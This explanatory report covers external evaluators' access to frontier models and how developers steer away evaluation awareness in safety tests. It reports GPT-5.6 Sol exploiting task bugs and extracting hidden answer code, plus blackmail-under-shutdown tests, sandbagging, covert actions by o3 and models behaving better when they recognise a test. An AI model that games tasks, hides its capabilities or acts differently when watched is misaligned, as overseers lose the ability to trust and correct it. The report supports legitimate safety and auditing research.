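The access was enough to catch the model cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's software tasks and, in one case, extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The cheating made it hard to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that it completes with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

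METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But if a later model misbehaved less, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. METR says that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't rule this out without deep access to a developer's internal systems. That could mean access to training and monitoring records as much as to activations. Steering might partly help, for instance by showing whether the model behaves worse when an auditor suppresses its recognition of a test, but METR couldn't try it.

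METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR had obtained better terms a few months earlier. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start running without their developer's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could on a small scale, but that they couldn't make such an operation hard to stop.

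None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, but each could redact its own non-public information and could withdraw silently before approving any of that information for publication. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it argued over redactions. In some cases it also left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

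The Frontier Risk Report thus gave METR more information and editorial freedom than the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but about the same access to the models. The report also came first, so OpenAI required approval in the later project after agreeing to freer terms in the earlier one. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise of this kind, from August to October 2026, and a September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic. It also lists a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement. Both developers publish weights, so an evaluator could study those models' internals without asking.

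### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also work under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its models' abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse. Early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, helped CAISI's team learn how the system worked.

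After the release, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access. This valuable finding depended on knowing how the product fitted together and didn't require looking at activations.

UK AISI has also published white-box research. Its 2025 work tested whether probes and other methods could detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The researchers studied open-weight models, so the work shows that the institute has the skills but doesn't show that developers have given it white-box access. It could have such access under a confidential agreement, but nobody could then cite it as public evidence of a model's safety.

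### The promise of employee-like access

The limits of ordinary evaluation became a public issue in 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI capabilities to advance more slowly. According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, he wanted all frontier companies to give embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether companies kept their safety commitments, report incidents and assess alignment, meaning whether the models act as their developers intend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day.

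Anthropic announced its first evaluator six days later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. The evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

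Employee-comparable access could include steering, since some Anthropic employees steer models as part of their job, but it could equally mean the access of an employee who has never used an interpretability tool. Anthropic said in September that many details were still undecided, and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* adds that the arrangement isn't exclusive, and that Anthropic planned to name other evaluators within weeks.

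Accenture's independence is also open to question. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted evaluators that are not owned by a frontier company, do no other significant business with one and are not paid according to their findings. An ordinary fee is allowed under these conditions, but the limit on other business is harder for Accenture to meet because it earns money by helping clients deploy AI.

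Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would take part at its own expense. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

### OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo and Transluce

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that by 22 September OpenAI had published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors. These included time for OpenAI to fix problems before anyone made them public.

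On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which includes rules for on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI said the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

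Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his Substack, thezvi, quotes both Apollo's announcement and OpenAI's. Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests don't bring out subversion.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
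- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

In the first stage, OpenAI is to give Apollo selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, along with training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* also lists relevant code and the results of reinforcement learning, training in which the model tries tasks and receives rewards. Apollo will see the rewards and the available reasoning, and can query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable.

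Apollo will publish two reports, including an account of the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information supports a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects its argument. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers therefore get some indication that information is missing, but they still have to trust Apollo when it publishes a finding without the evidence.

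According to a summary of a post Apollo Research published on 8 November, verifying such claims requires persistent, deep access. Access to selected models for four months is a start, but it isn't persistent.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR can sample checkpoints from the run and read records of the model's attempts at tasks, along with OpenAI's monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within the agreed scope. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further agreement. The published terms don't specify how long METR's work will last. Like the other assessors, METR can publish after OpenAI has redacted confidential information.

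OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying in October that outsiders running experiments should ideally have the same code and infrastructure access as an employee studying similar questions. This standard is useful because it ties access to the question being studied. An evaluator studying fraud in the accounts department wouldn't need activations, but one studying whether a model conceals its goals should have whatever access OpenAI's interpretability team has, including write access.

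Even a narrow agreement may give METR more time than it had before. When two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site over three visits. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, will spend an initial six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's initial training. OpenAI will provide selected models, the tests and their results, documentation, computing power and conversations with some researchers. Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. The two organisations intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would have access to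 more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

The wording of these agreements suggests that METR and Apollo will mostly query checkpoints. A checkpoint contains a model's full weights, but someone who can only send it prompts has black-box access. Comparing many checkpoints alongside training records is still far more informative than testing one finished model. The parties have not disclosed whether Apollo, METR or Transluce can also read or change activations. OpenAI has promised Apollo and Transluce the tools for independent testing, which may or may not include this access.

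### Is Goodfire auditing OpenAI?

Goodfire's agreement is the only one of the four that clearly covers model internals. A Chinese-language report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, summarises Goodfire's announcement. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will work at OpenAI and use Goodfire's platform to monitor models during training, investigate unexpected behaviour and help improve alignment. They will have deep access to internal models and systems, including internal signals from the training process, which almost certainly means they can read activations. Neither company has disclosed whether Goodfire can steer the models, although tracing the cause of a behaviour would be hard without changing something and observing the effect.

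Goodfire's work with OpenAI is an exception to the rule that outsiders don't see inside closed models. But OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience, and they will use the findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work progresses. Neither company has disclosed how long the work will last or on what terms Goodfire can publish unfavourable results.

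An audit, as Brundage and colleagues use the term, gives other people assurance about a stated claim. By that definition, Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks like a service. Apollo has four claims to assess and two reports to write, while Goodfire is helping OpenAI find and fix problems. If Goodfire finds a deceptive tendency during training and OpenAI removes it, the model may well be safer, but the public may never learn that the tendency existed or whether the fix worked. Mowshowitz says the arrangement resembles contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

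Goodfire's finances make it harder to treat as an auditor. OpenAI had explored buying it for more than $5 billion, about four times its valuation in February 2026. IT之家, citing The Information, reports that Goodfire's management thought it could be worth more in the long run as an independent company selling to several AI developers. Goodfire's refusal kept OpenAI from owning its assessor, but Goodfire still hopes to earn money from the companies it would assess. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. The sum is small, but the investment is somewhat at odds with the researchers' letter.

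The work could still be useful for oversight. Goodfire could turn part of it into an audit by naming a claim in advance, such as that a particular model has no detectable representation of being tested, and agreeing to publish the result either way. Alternatively, Apollo could use Goodfire's tools to test its own fourth claim, about whether the reasoning behind subversion is detectable. An auditor with no commercial interest in the tools would then choose and interpret the experiments. The published terms don't show that OpenAI plans either arrangement.

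### Does this count as employee-like access?

Critics said almost immediately that OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said the assessors had very narrow scopes, only two seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

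This matters because assessors can ask only about what they have reason to suspect. Von Arx argues that employees point out the blind spots. An employee who has seen a worrying result may also hesitate to mention it if the company has to know about the conversation first.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar complaints. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said that Altman had overpromised in September and that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back" the promise. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company, long after Altman had publicly committed to much more. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI ostensibly fired all three for improperly sharing information during an outside safety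 collaboration. He argues that the firings, justified or not, could discourage other employees from speaking to assessors. The three have an obvious grievance, but the published terms support their main point.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can use an existing process to get formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

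OpenAI's reply fairly defends starting with a pilot, but it doesn't show that the pilot is what Altman promised. Employees don't usually have to negotiate which colleagues they can talk to, or leave after six weeks. The scope also differs from Amodei's proposal. As Mowshowitz points out, none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Anthropic's promise is wider as written but vaguer, while Apollo's terms are specific enough to criticise.

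The argument has mostly been about access to people and documents. An assessor with access to Slack might learn that a team had seen an alarming feature in a model, but would still need access to the model to check what the feature does. An assessor with full permission to steer the model but no access to Slack could miss a problem that many employees were discussing. OpenAI could grant either kind of access without the other.

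### Permissions by party

The table reflects information published as of late November 2026. "Not listed" means that the evaluator described its access but didn't mention the operation. "Undisclosed" means that it's unclear from the published terms whether access includes the operation.

| Party | Models | Sample text | Raw reasoning | Read activations | Steer | Fine-tune or hold weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
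| Developers | Their own, released or not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Users of open-weight models | Any they can download and run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Users of hosted research tools | Open-weight models the host selects | Yes | Depends on the model | Varies by service | Varies by service | Usually not through the service |
| METR, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
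| METR, February–March 2026 | Internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Closed models under voluntary agreements | Yes | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic's models, including some in training | Yes | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
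| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints | Yes | Yes, where available | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints from the largest reinforcement learning run | Yes | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, including unreleased ones | Yes | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models during training | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Almost certainly | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

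## How developers use steering in their own safety tests

A safety test should show how a model would behave if the situation were real. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether a model will resort to blackmail after it learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds compromising information about the engineer. Recent Claude models sometimes write in their reasoning that such a scenario looks like a test. When a model writes this and then declines to blackmail the engineer, the testers don't know whether it would also decline outside a test.

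Testers can try to write more convincing scenarios, but a developer with write access can also keep the scenario and suppress the model's recognition that it is a test. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and published the results in the models' system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases.

### How the suppression works

Anthropic's procedure has four steps:

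1. Derive a direction at every layer from contrasting prompts, in pairs that are as similar as possible except that one describes a test and the other doesn't.
2. Run a set of safety tests on the unchanged model.
3. Run them again while subtracting the direction from the model's activations.
4. Run them once more while subtracting a direction that has nothing to do with tests.

If the model misbehaves more when testers suppress the test-related direction, but not when they subtract an unrelated one, its recognition of the test was probably restraining it. Without the unrelated direction as a comparison, testers couldn't rule out that any disturbance to the activations makes the model misbehave more.

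At each layer l, the change is

h′ₗ = hₗ − 0.1 · s · vₗ

Here vₗ is the direction for that layer, and s is one scaling number for the whole model. Anthropic chose s so that, at the middle layer, a strength of 1 would subtract a vector as long as the activations are on average. Suppose that average length is 200 and the direction at the middle layer has length 50. Then s is 4, and a strength of 0.1 subtracts a vector of length 20. At a layer where the direction has length 10, the same strength subtracts a vector of length 4.

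Steering at a strength of 0.1 changes activations at every layer, and the residual stream carries each change upward, so by the upper layers the total change can be much larger than a tenth of a typical activation. Anthropic found that 0.1 was roughly the highest strength at which garbled or otherwise strange output remained negligible.

### Claude Opus 4.6

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried four steering directions. One came from a pair of sentences, the first describing the assistant as an AI being tested through a simulated conversation and the second as an AI having a conversation with a user. Another contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one. The other two used a larger set of system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. The controls used pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train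 left the station."

Steering had the clearest effect in Anthropic's automated behavioural audits, in which another AI model plays out scenarios with Claude and scores the transcripts. Suppressing the testing-versus-conversation direction made Claude mention tests less often and moderately increased its rate of misaligned behaviour. That rate was higher than the normal rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but lower than that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects.

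Most of the increase came from Claude cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it and following harmful system prompts. Self-preservation, power-seeking and unprompted deception of users rose less. Anthropic also ran three tests of more dramatic misconduct: blackmail, framing someone for a crime, and sabotaging research. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in all three, even where Claude mentioned tests much less often. It also stayed near zero in a test of sycophancy and when a system prompt asked Claude to mislead a user subtly.

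Anthropic used the same method to look for sandbagging on two sets of biology questions. If Claude had been hiding knowledge because it recognised a test, suppressing that recognition should have raised its scores. Anthropic also suppressed directions related to refusal, in case Claude was holding back answers it considered dangerous. Neither change had a significant effect. However, these question sets weren't the dangerous-capability tests that Anthropic's safety policy requires, so the result is little evidence about sandbagging on those tests.

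The near-zero results are less reassuring because steering seems to have only partly suppressed Claude's awareness of the test. Anthropic checked this with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, which it applied to 50 random tokens from each reply in the blackmail test. Without steering, the oracle detected very high rates of awareness that Claude hadn't put into words. Steering reduced those rates substantially but left them fairly high. It nearly eliminated written mentions of the test, so a tester who had looked only at the written reasoning would have thought the suppression had worked almost perfectly.

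The increase in misuse is also hard to interpret. Anthropic offers two explanations. Claude may behave better when it recognises a test, in which case ordinary evaluations underestimate how often it would help with real misuse. Or checking whether it is being tested may be part of how Claude detects suspicious requests, including real misuse. In that case, the steering has disabled one of Claude's defences, and the higher rate doesn't predict its behaviour with real users.

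A third possibility is that the steering overshoots. Anthropic subtracts the same vector regardless of how strongly the model represents a test at a given token. If the activation contains 3 units of the direction and the steering removes 5, the result is −2, which may make Claude more trusting than in any ordinary conversation.

Applying the same suppression to real attempts at misuse, where there is no test to recognise, could separate these explanations. If Claude became equally compliant there, the direction would probably be part of its general suspicion of harmful requests. A developer could run this comparison because it has the steering tools and some real transcripts. An outside auditor would need permission to use both.

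### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, steering all layers at the same strength and using similar controls. An automated pipeline wrote the prompts, and Anthropic used three new directions. The first contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, the second contrasted outputs under review with outputs that nobody reviews, and the third contrasted agents that behave differently when observed with agents that don't. The third direction represents hypocrisy as much as awareness, so suppressing it could affect behaviour by reducing hypocrisy rather than awareness.

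The results were similar. Suppressing the directions made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more, though still less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Cooperation with misuse again rose most. Unprompted deception and compliance with harmful system prompts rose less, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The rise in deception came from slightly higher scores across transcripts, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 even after steering.

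Anthropic changed both the steering directions and the set of audit scenarios between the two cards, so the cards don't establish that Mythos Preview depends less on evaluation awareness than Opus 4.6 does. The more useful result is that in both cards, suppressing that awareness mostly increased cooperation with misuse and produced no severe deception.

### Natural language autoencoders

Steering against awareness shows how it affects a model's behavior, but developers also need to know how often the model is aware without steering. To detect awareness that models don't mention, Anthropic uses a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool that turned activations into written explanations in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

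An NLA has the same overall design as a sparse autoencoder, with text in the middle instead of a list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes an explanation z. The other, the activation reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average of

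‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. The verbalizer learns through reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a better reconstruction. If the text leaves out something important about the activation, the reconstructor has difficulty recovering it. The finished NLAs accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. Early runs sometimes degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. An NLA may therefore write plausible descriptions of a model's thoughts partly because it has learned what such descriptions look like.

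NLA explanations also contain false claims. They sometimes mention quotations or people that don't appear in the text the model was reading. Researchers can catch these mistakes by checking the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model has concluded this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and that claims recurring across several tokens were more reliable. The team looks for repeated themes and then tests them by other methods.

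An NLA can also supply a direction for steering. In one experiment, the system prompt gave Claude Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's explanation of a token in the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered Claude with the difference between the two reconstructions. Claude gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than when they steered with a random direction. This is evidence that the explanation described something Claude used to choose its answer, which reading the explanation alone could not have shown.

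### What the percentages measure

In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should have the same kinds of access as a developer's own testers, and supports the case with three figures on awareness. Two are for Claude Mythos Preview: 0.8% for stated awareness and 6.5% for unstated awareness. The third is that NLA explanations showed signs of awareness 16% of the time, but it comes from a different model and a different kind of count.

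The Mythos Preview figures are shares of turns (single replies by the model) in Anthropic's behavioural audits. Anthropic first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It then used the verbalizer on the token just before each reply and had a grader check the explanation for signs of awareness. The grader found no awareness, stated or unstated, in 83.0% of turns, couldn't confidently classify 9.4%, and found awareness in the remaining 7.6%. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card, gives the breakdown from Anthropic's chart: 6.5% of turns had only unstated awareness, 0.8% only stated, and 0.3% both.

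The model therefore stated awareness of a test in 1.1% of turns, and the verbalizer detected awareness in 6.8%. Awareness was about six times as common in the activations as in the text, slightly less than the eightfold gap between 0.8% and 6.5%. The verbalizer also isn't a complete detector, since in 0.8% of turns the model mentioned a test but the verbalizer gave no clear sign of it.

The rate looks higher when counted by conversation. Anthropic found no unstated awareness in 71.3% of conversations, so up to 28.7% had some. For comparison, it examined about 2,700 turns from its own staff's use of Claude Code, a programming tool. Seven turns, or roughly 0.3%, showed unstated awareness, and none showed stated awareness. The verbalizer is therefore unlikely to be reporting awareness everywhere. But the staff were mostly doing ordinary programming, and Anthropic notes that false alarms might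 be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

The 16% figure comes from a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 takes destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while writing code. The model never mentioned being tested during that test. Anthropic reports 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and under 1% for claude.ai conversations that users had allowed to be used in training.

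These figures are shares of transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated an explanation for each, and counted the transcript as aware if even one explanation mentioned an evaluation. This rule can turn very rare signs into a substantial percentage. If each explanation had an independent 0.35% chance of mentioning a test, then

1 − (1 − 0.0035)⁵⁰ ≈ 16%

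of transcripts would count as aware. Explanations from the same transcript aren't independent, so this only illustrates the scale. Still, a rate of 16% is compatible with nearly all the explanations containing no sign of awareness.

The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness in fewer transcripts than the number that openly mentioned it, apparently because it sampled only 50 tokens from replies that run to thousands. The activation oracle had given very high rates in the same test. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the question put to an oracle can lead it to make up a fitting answer, so neither tool gives a dependable absolute rate.

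Comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude towards awareness, the NLA measure rose on all six tests, and it fell on all six when they steered the other way. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were within the noise. The rewriting is the more independent check because it doesn't use a steering direction built from sentences about tests.

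These percentages don't show that awareness changed what a model did. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that made Mythos Preview especially aware and the others. In one scenario, the model refused to help a user buy weapons-grade uranium, citing proliferation, while the verbalizer's output described a safety evaluation. The model may well have refused a real buyer too. Testers have to change the model's awareness to find out whether it affects the model's behavior.

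### Editing the reasoning instead

In a 2025 joint project on scheming, OpenAI and Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, and measured how often it then took covert actions, meaning actions it concealed. Apollo Research reports that the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being in an evaluation, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it.

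The starting rates probably differ because the experiments began with different transcripts, some in which o3 had mentioned an evaluation and others in which it hadn't. If so, removing the mention raised the rate of covert actions almost exactly to the level of transcripts that had never contained one, and inserting a mention lowered the rate by about half of the gap between the starting rates. These opposite changes are good evidence that the written awareness affected o3's behaviour, since a general disruption from editing would be unlikely to raise the rate in one case and lower it in the other.

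Unlike steering, text editing lets anyone read exactly what changed and needs no access to activations. But testers must be able to see a model's raw reasoning, alter it and have the model continue from the altered version, which a standard interface doesn't allow. Editing also removes only what the model has written, so if o3 still recognised the test after the edit, the experiment would have underestimated the effect of awareness. Steering can affect unstated awareness too, though the Opus 4.6 results show that it may not remove all of it.

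The two companies' results also concern different behaviour. Removing the awareness nearly doubled covert actions in o3, while suppressing it in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview mainly made the models more willing to help people do harm. This could reflect a real difference between the models, but the tests and methods also differed.

Google DeepMind's published safety case on scheming relied on tests of whether a model had the stealth and situational awareness it would need to scheme. The tests did not intervene on the model's internals. Outside reviewers of the safety case worried that a model might deliberately underperform. Suppressing evaluation awareness during the tests, as Anthropic did with its biology questions, would address that worry if the suppression worked well enough.

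### Later Claude models

Results for Claude Opus 4.7 were less reassuring than those for earlier models, in which steering had produced little deception. All Things How, a technology site, reports that suppressing the model's representations of evaluation awareness increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in those earlier models. Anthropic thought the finding needed further work and released the model before fully resolving it.

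In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that both that model and Claude Opus 4.8 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, which the models did not always state. Anthropic also introduced more detailed measurements of this awareness. It found that Claude Sonnet 5 stated such awareness significantly more often than earlier models.

A model that says it may be in a test is easier to study than one that suspects this without saying so, and testers can discount the transcripts in which it says so. More stated awareness therefore isn't necessarily worse. But as awareness becomes more common, fewer of the remaining transcripts show how the model behaves when it treats a situation as real. A developer then has to rely more on interventions such as steering, whose results outsiders can't reproduce.

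### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can test the method on open-weight models, but they can't check its results on Claude. Anthropic printed some of its contrasting prompts in full, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained NLAs for several open-weight models. Anyone with suitable hardware can therefore suppress evaluation awareness in an open model and see whether misbehaviour rises. If the method failed there, that would be a reason to doubt it in general, but success wouldn't establish how much Claude's behaviour changes.

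The Mythos Preview system card is unclear about which steering directions worked. Anthropic reports that suppressing all three awareness directions increased misaligned behaviour, but a little later writes that "the other evaluation awareness vectors" had more modest or nonsignificant effects, without having singled one out. The sentence appears word for word in the earlier Opus 4.6 card, where it makes sense because a single direction had produced most of the effect. It is probably left over from that card.

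Outsiders can't revisit several of the choices Anthropic made in these tests. The text of both cards describes the rise in misbehaviour as moderate and indicates its size by comparison with other Claude models. In Opus 4.6, only one of four directions had a substantial effect, so the result depends heavily on which directions Anthropic tried, and an auditor who tried a fifth might have found more. For Mythos Preview, even an auditor with full access to the final model couldn't repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic steered an earlier version.

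Using Claude models as graders is another difficulty. A LessWrong post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, objects that the evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same objection applies to the steering experiments. In the Opus 4.6 oracle check, for example, a Claude model decided which explanations counted as signs of awareness. An outsider would need the transcripts from Anthropic to have people or an unrelated model regrade them.

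Ordinary access to a model may not be enough to repeat even the unsteered part of an experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Claude's preference for even numbers, the starting point of their reward experiment, apparently didn't appear through the public interface. They think the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and of how the model generates text.

These limits affect formal reviews too. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 claimed that its alignment assessment, which included interpretability work, had found no evidence of dangerous and coherent misaligned goals. It also claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from this kind of assessment. METR (2026) reviewed the report and drew on public evidence that included the system card. A reviewer relying on such evidence can judge whether the steering results support the claims,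 but has to trust the developer that the results are right.

Anthropic could reduce that dependence without giving anyone write access. It could publish the scores for each direction and control, list every direction and strength it tried, and let an auditor read a random sample of steered and unsteered transcripts. The auditor could then regrade the behaviour and check whether the steered replies were coherent. Testing a new direction would still require access to the model.

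## Whether access to internals improves audits

Giving auditors access to a model's internals takes developers' time and increases their security risks, so it's only worth doing if it improves audits. Since at least 2024, researchers have debated whether it does. More recently, they have tested this by planting behaviours in models and checking which auditors find them. The arguments for internal access are fairly strong, but the experimental results are mixed.

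### The dispute over black-box tests

A finite number of test questions can't rule out bad behaviour on other inputs. Casper and colleagues also raise several practical objections to black-box tests. Auditors try the inputs they think are relevant, so they tend to miss failures that only an unusual input triggers, such as a backdoor. They also can't examine a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests in advance can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the faulty reasoning.

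An auditor with access to a model's gradients can search systematically for inputs that make the model fail. Casper and colleagues argue that passing such a search justifies more trust in a model than passing tests based on an auditor's guesses. They want auditors to have more access when an audit calls for more scrutiny, and to disclose what access they had so that readers can interpret the result.

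Seth and Sankarapu consider black-box evidence sufficient for showing that a model has some ability or for putting limits on its bias, but insufficient for showing that a model has no hidden objective or never deceives. They call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when an independent party can't repeat the check under similar conditions or when what testers observed doesn't support what the developer claims.

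Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Black-box tests don't expose the developer's code or data, and they're cheap enough to repeat often. The same test works on systems built in different ways, so auditors can keep using it when a developer changes its methods. Cen and Alur also think black-box evidence is the most conclusive kind, because auditors can attribute it directly to the system. For example, a hiring program's rejection of an applicant is an action by the program, whereas a suspicious pattern in its activations may never affect a decision.

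Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always enough. It can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and auditors often need extra information, such as token probabilities. Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about what access auditors should get by default. Casper and colleagues would give deep access wherever an audit needs to be rigorous, while Cen and Alur would start with black-box access and add whatever a particular test requires, which they think often won't include the whole training pipeline.

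The two sides also have different audits in mind. Cen and Alur's case study is a New York City law that requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. A simple hiring tool is unlikely to recognise an audit and change its behaviour, but an advanced language model might.

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis works like a legal presumption that one party has to disprove. If the presumption is that a model has no hidden objective, a single transcript that reveals one can disprove it, so black-box access may be enough. When the developer instead has to disprove the presumption that the model has a hidden objective, Cen and Alur's framework leads to the same conclusion as Seth and Sankarapu's argument, because a model that conceals its objective would pass a behavioural test too. This doesn't establish that today's internal methods can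 do better.

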